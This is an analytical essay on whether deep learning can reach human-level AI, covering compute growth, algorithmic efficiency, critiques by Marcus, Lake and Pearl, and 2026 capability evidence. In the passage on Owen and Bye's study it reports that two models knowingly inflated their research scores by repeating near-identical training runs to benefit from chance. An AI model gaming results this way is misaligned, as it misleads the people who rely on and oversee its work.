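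The other paper, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), examines chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, and steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Neither paper rules out the way around this limit that Bergal had in mind. Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2020 that further progress would need far more efficient methods, and estimates since then suggest that developers found them.

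In newer work, the group studied where those gains came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), including Thompson, start *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. When they added innovations they had not tested, using other published results, the total was still below 100-fold.

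Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began to replace an older kind of language network, the LSTM, around 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM is modest in small training runs and very large in big ones. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this effect of scale, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their paper, adds a correction made in 2022, when developers realised that they had been dividing compute badly between model size and the amount of data.

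This weakens the case that algorithms can replace compute, since a method that helps only in huge training runs is much less useful if runs stop growing. But the effect may be small from one year to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen just over threefold. If the company had kept its compute at 10²⁵, the new methods would have given a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress over short periods like this, which would mean their figures are only slightly inflated. The transformer's gain looks so large partly because researchers measured it after years of growth in compute.

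Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers must test their ideas. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the labour, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by 46% if compute stays fixed, and doubling both doubles the speed. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute Anthropic would have had reason to buy. Despite the credit given to algorithms, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

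Thompson's group, MIT FutureTech, sees the same pattern in the field's history. Its *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers had many of AI's foundational ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to use them, so algorithms were probably not what held the field back.

Because algorithms depend on compute, progress could plausibly slow more than the 60% figure suggests. Suppose that, once spending stopped growing, efficiency rose only threefold a year instead of sixfold. Effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year, and progress, measured in factors of ten, would run at about 40% of its present pace. Diminishing returns could make this serious slowdown worse. But fourfold growth for ten years is still a millionfold increase. To conclude from a compute shortage that the chance is below 5%, a sceptic has to argue that efficiency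 gains would nearly stop as well, or that human-level AI would remain out of reach even with a million times more effective compute than developers will have in 2030.

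## Can deep learning reach human level?

More compute would not help if deep learning were the wrong method. Deep learning models might be unable to reach human level at any size, or getting them there might be too difficult and unprofitable in practice.

In AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, Bergal and Robert Long had already collected published arguments that deep learning can't reach human level. They listed arguments that they found plausible or that other researchers took seriously, without judging which were strong. They left out arguments that a machine might lack consciousness, since a machine that performed as well as people would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

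Many of the arguments claim that human-level AI needs a certain ability and that current methods can't produce it. AI Impacts notes that one can reject either claim. The talk listed four supposed gaps, none of which Bergal considered established: built-in knowledge of the world, enough training data, models of cause and effect, and hierarchical structure.

### Built-in knowledge and the need for data

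Two-month-old infants already expect objects to persist, to stay in one piece and not to pass through each other. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues call such early abilities "start-up software" because children use them to learn other things faster. They doubted that the neural networks of the time had anything similar.

Their main example was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had trained a network on about 924 hours of play, and it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Two of Lake's co-authors watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, then scored about as well as the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible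 score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, attributed deep learning's need for data to its failure to go beyond the training examples. In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to produce a final 1. A person would probably have noticed that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus concluded that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it.

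Both arguments are strongest against a network that has little experience before each task. Lake and colleagues claimed that people have start-up software, innate or learned, before they face a new task, so they never start from scratch. Today's language models don't start from scratch either, because developers first train them on an enormous amount of text. In 2018, Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but current chatbots answer these easily.

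Models have also begun to learn new games from little practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a test in which models play a board game ten times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and the largest improvements were close to those of humans. Even the best models used to have trouble with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, but within six months they were winning more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

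These results close much of the gap that Frostbite exposed. But language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so people still learn more from less data. This difference would keep AI below human level only if developers could not get enough data for some necessary skill, which is how Bergal framed the worry.

### Cause and effect

The most precise argument comes from Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

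- **Association:** how likely is recovery among patients who took a drug? In symbols, this is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that we observe *x*.
- **Intervention:** how likely is recovery if we give patients the drug? This is *P*(*y* | do(*x*)).
- **Counterfactuals:** would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

Information from one level can't answer questions from a higher one without further assumptions. For example, suppose that 200 patients have an illness, half of them severely, and that doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

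| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All patients | 54 of 100 (54%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often, but only because they were sicker to begin with. To find the drug's effect, take the recovery rate at each level of severity, *z*, and weight it by how common that level is:

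*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

This gives 70% with the drug and 60% without it, so the drug helps. But if the drug had made those cases severe, the bottom row would be the right comparison, and the drug would do harm. The numbers are the same either way, so more data of the same kind would not show which is true. Finding out requires an experiment or prior knowledge of what causes what. Pearl argued that machine learning systems only fit patterns in data, so they can learn only associations.

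The logic is sound, but it limits today's systems less than Pearl suggested. Their training text contains reports of experiments and people's explanations of causes, so a model can learn why doctors prescribe a drug much as a medical student does. In reinforcement learning, a model also acts and observes the results, which is a form of intervention. Pearl says children learn the effects of interventions in this way, through play.

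Debugging offers indirect evidence that models can use such knowledge. It requires working out what causes a failure, often by changing something and running the program again, and models now do this well. Counterfactual reasoning is harder to judge, because a model may answer correctly by repeating a familiar explanation.

### Hierarchical structure

In the sentence "the girl who beat the boys won a prize", "the boys" stands next to "won", but a reader has to see that one clause sits inside another to know that the girl won the prize. Marcus argued that deep learning had no natural way to represent such structure, because it learned correlations among features in what was effectively a flat list. He cited a 2017 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in which networks performed well despite small differences between training and test but failed when they had to combine familiar parts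 systematically.

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Transformers have since replaced them in the leading language models. Current models write long computer programs and formal proofs, which consist of parts nested inside other parts and can fail because of one misplaced piece. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The models evidently learned to handle a good deal of hierarchy without anyone building it in, though they may still fail on combinations unlike any they have seen.

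### What AI can and can't do in late 2026

The October papers are also the best evidence of how far deep learning has come. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 it attempted. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported.

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Fortnow, the AI's proof was machine-checked, and researchers found simpler ones within days.

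This weakens another argument on the AI Impacts list. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had pointed out that some problems take a very long time to solve, and he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. One of his examples was whether P equals NP, which had been open for 47 years and is in the same field as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is still open, but AI can now settle questions of that kind.

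METR measures progress on longer pieces of work by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on their largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

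The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent growth has been from one hour upwards, outside this range, so the finding gives no reason to discount it.

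Models do much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

They have also struggled to invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new training technique. The results were compared with those of a recently published human technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and it seems to have come from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

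Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. So in this case they could tell a lucky result from a real effect, but someone would still have to check all their research.

Two newer models still failed to fully match the published technique, even though it was probably in their training data. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them. But the test is demanding, because the human technique was a known success and most researchers with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

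None of these results involves physical work. AI Impacts included manipulation with a robot arm in its list of unsolved, decades-old problems. Manipulation matters a great deal for HLMI, which covers every task, but human-level AI in the sense of intellectual work doesn't require it.

### Do these systems still use current methods?

A sceptic might reply that today's systems no longer use the methods Bergal discussed. They are still neural networks, but developers now also train them with extensive reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the models reason at length before answering.

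AI Impacts defined current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and gave reinforcement learning as an example. Today's systems mostly fit that definition. Researchers already had neural networks, the transformer and reinforcement learning in 2020, and long reasoning uses the same kind of network to write out intermediate steps. The claim that current methods are fundamentally insufficient therefore looks much weaker now, although no system has yet matched people across all intellectual work.

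If "current methods" means the systems of 2020, the sceptics may have been right. Simply training larger versions of GPT-3 to predict text might never have produced the mathematics results. But then the argument doesn't imply a long wait, because developers found what was missing within a few years. The 5% question allows for whatever methods developers have by 2040, so a sceptic needs to argue that the remaining gaps require ideas that people, helped by AI, won't find in time.

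One of Bergal's warning signs, good simulated environments for training, has partly appeared. A programming task with automatic tests is a simple example, since a model can attempt it repeatedly and learn from each result without a person marking its work. Proof checkers allow the same in mathematics. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in both fields but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. No equally good environment exists for research judgement, and models remain weak at it.

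### Could it still be too hard in practice?

Even if deep learning can reach human level, investors may lose interest once it has automated the few tasks that are easy for neural networks. Bergal noted that people often gave self-driving cars as an example, because they had taken much longer than expected. Marcus had warned in 2018 that if driverless cars disappointed, funding for the whole field could fall sharply, as it had in the 1970s.

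Driverless cars did arrive late, but the fall in funding did not follow. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but people resist them anyway. The example is evidence of long delays between a promising demonstration and ordinary use, but some of the remaining delay comes from people's resistance rather than from the limits of neural networks.

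The delay also did little harm to AI investment, because customers paid to use language models for other kinds of work. Investors could still decide the returns don't justify the spending, but they have already funded far more progress than you would expect if money ran out after the easy tasks.

Another argument is that deep learning will bring diminishing returns, as many scientific fields have. Marcus quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who thought in 2017 that deep learning had already reached that stage for vision and speech. Bergal found the argument hard to use because it gives no date, and returns might not diminish until after AI reaches human level.

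Recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

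### Jobs first or generality first

Bergal thought that disagreements about practicality often came from two pictures of progress. In one, developers automate jobs one at a time, and AI reaches human level only when they have automated them all. This would probably take a long time, since in 2020 AI had not yet automated even the most basic jobs. In the other, developers first build something general, perhaps by approximating the human brain, and it then automates many jobs at once.

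If AI advances job by job, the share of work it has taken over is a fair measure of its progress, but if generality comes first, that share could stay small until quite late.

So far, AI's abilities have been closer to the second picture. Developers now sell general models that write software, prove theorems and play games, rather than a separate system for each occupation. Yet US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Unemployment is a crude measure of automation, since people who lose one job may find another. But if employers had widely adopted a machine that could cheaply do most intellectual work, unemployment would probably have been higher.

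One explanation is that the models are less general than they look. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. An employer can't replace a worker with a system that does two-thirds of each task well if a person still has to find and finish the rest.

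Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This gap makes success in mathematics a poor guide to when AI will match people at work with no clear test of success. It doesn't show that deep learning has reached a limit, because the gap can grow even while models improve at both kinds of task.

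Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Such delays could keep AI's economic effects small even after it reached human level, which weakens Bergal's suggestion that slow growth in AI's economic value would be evidence against human-level AI arriving soon.
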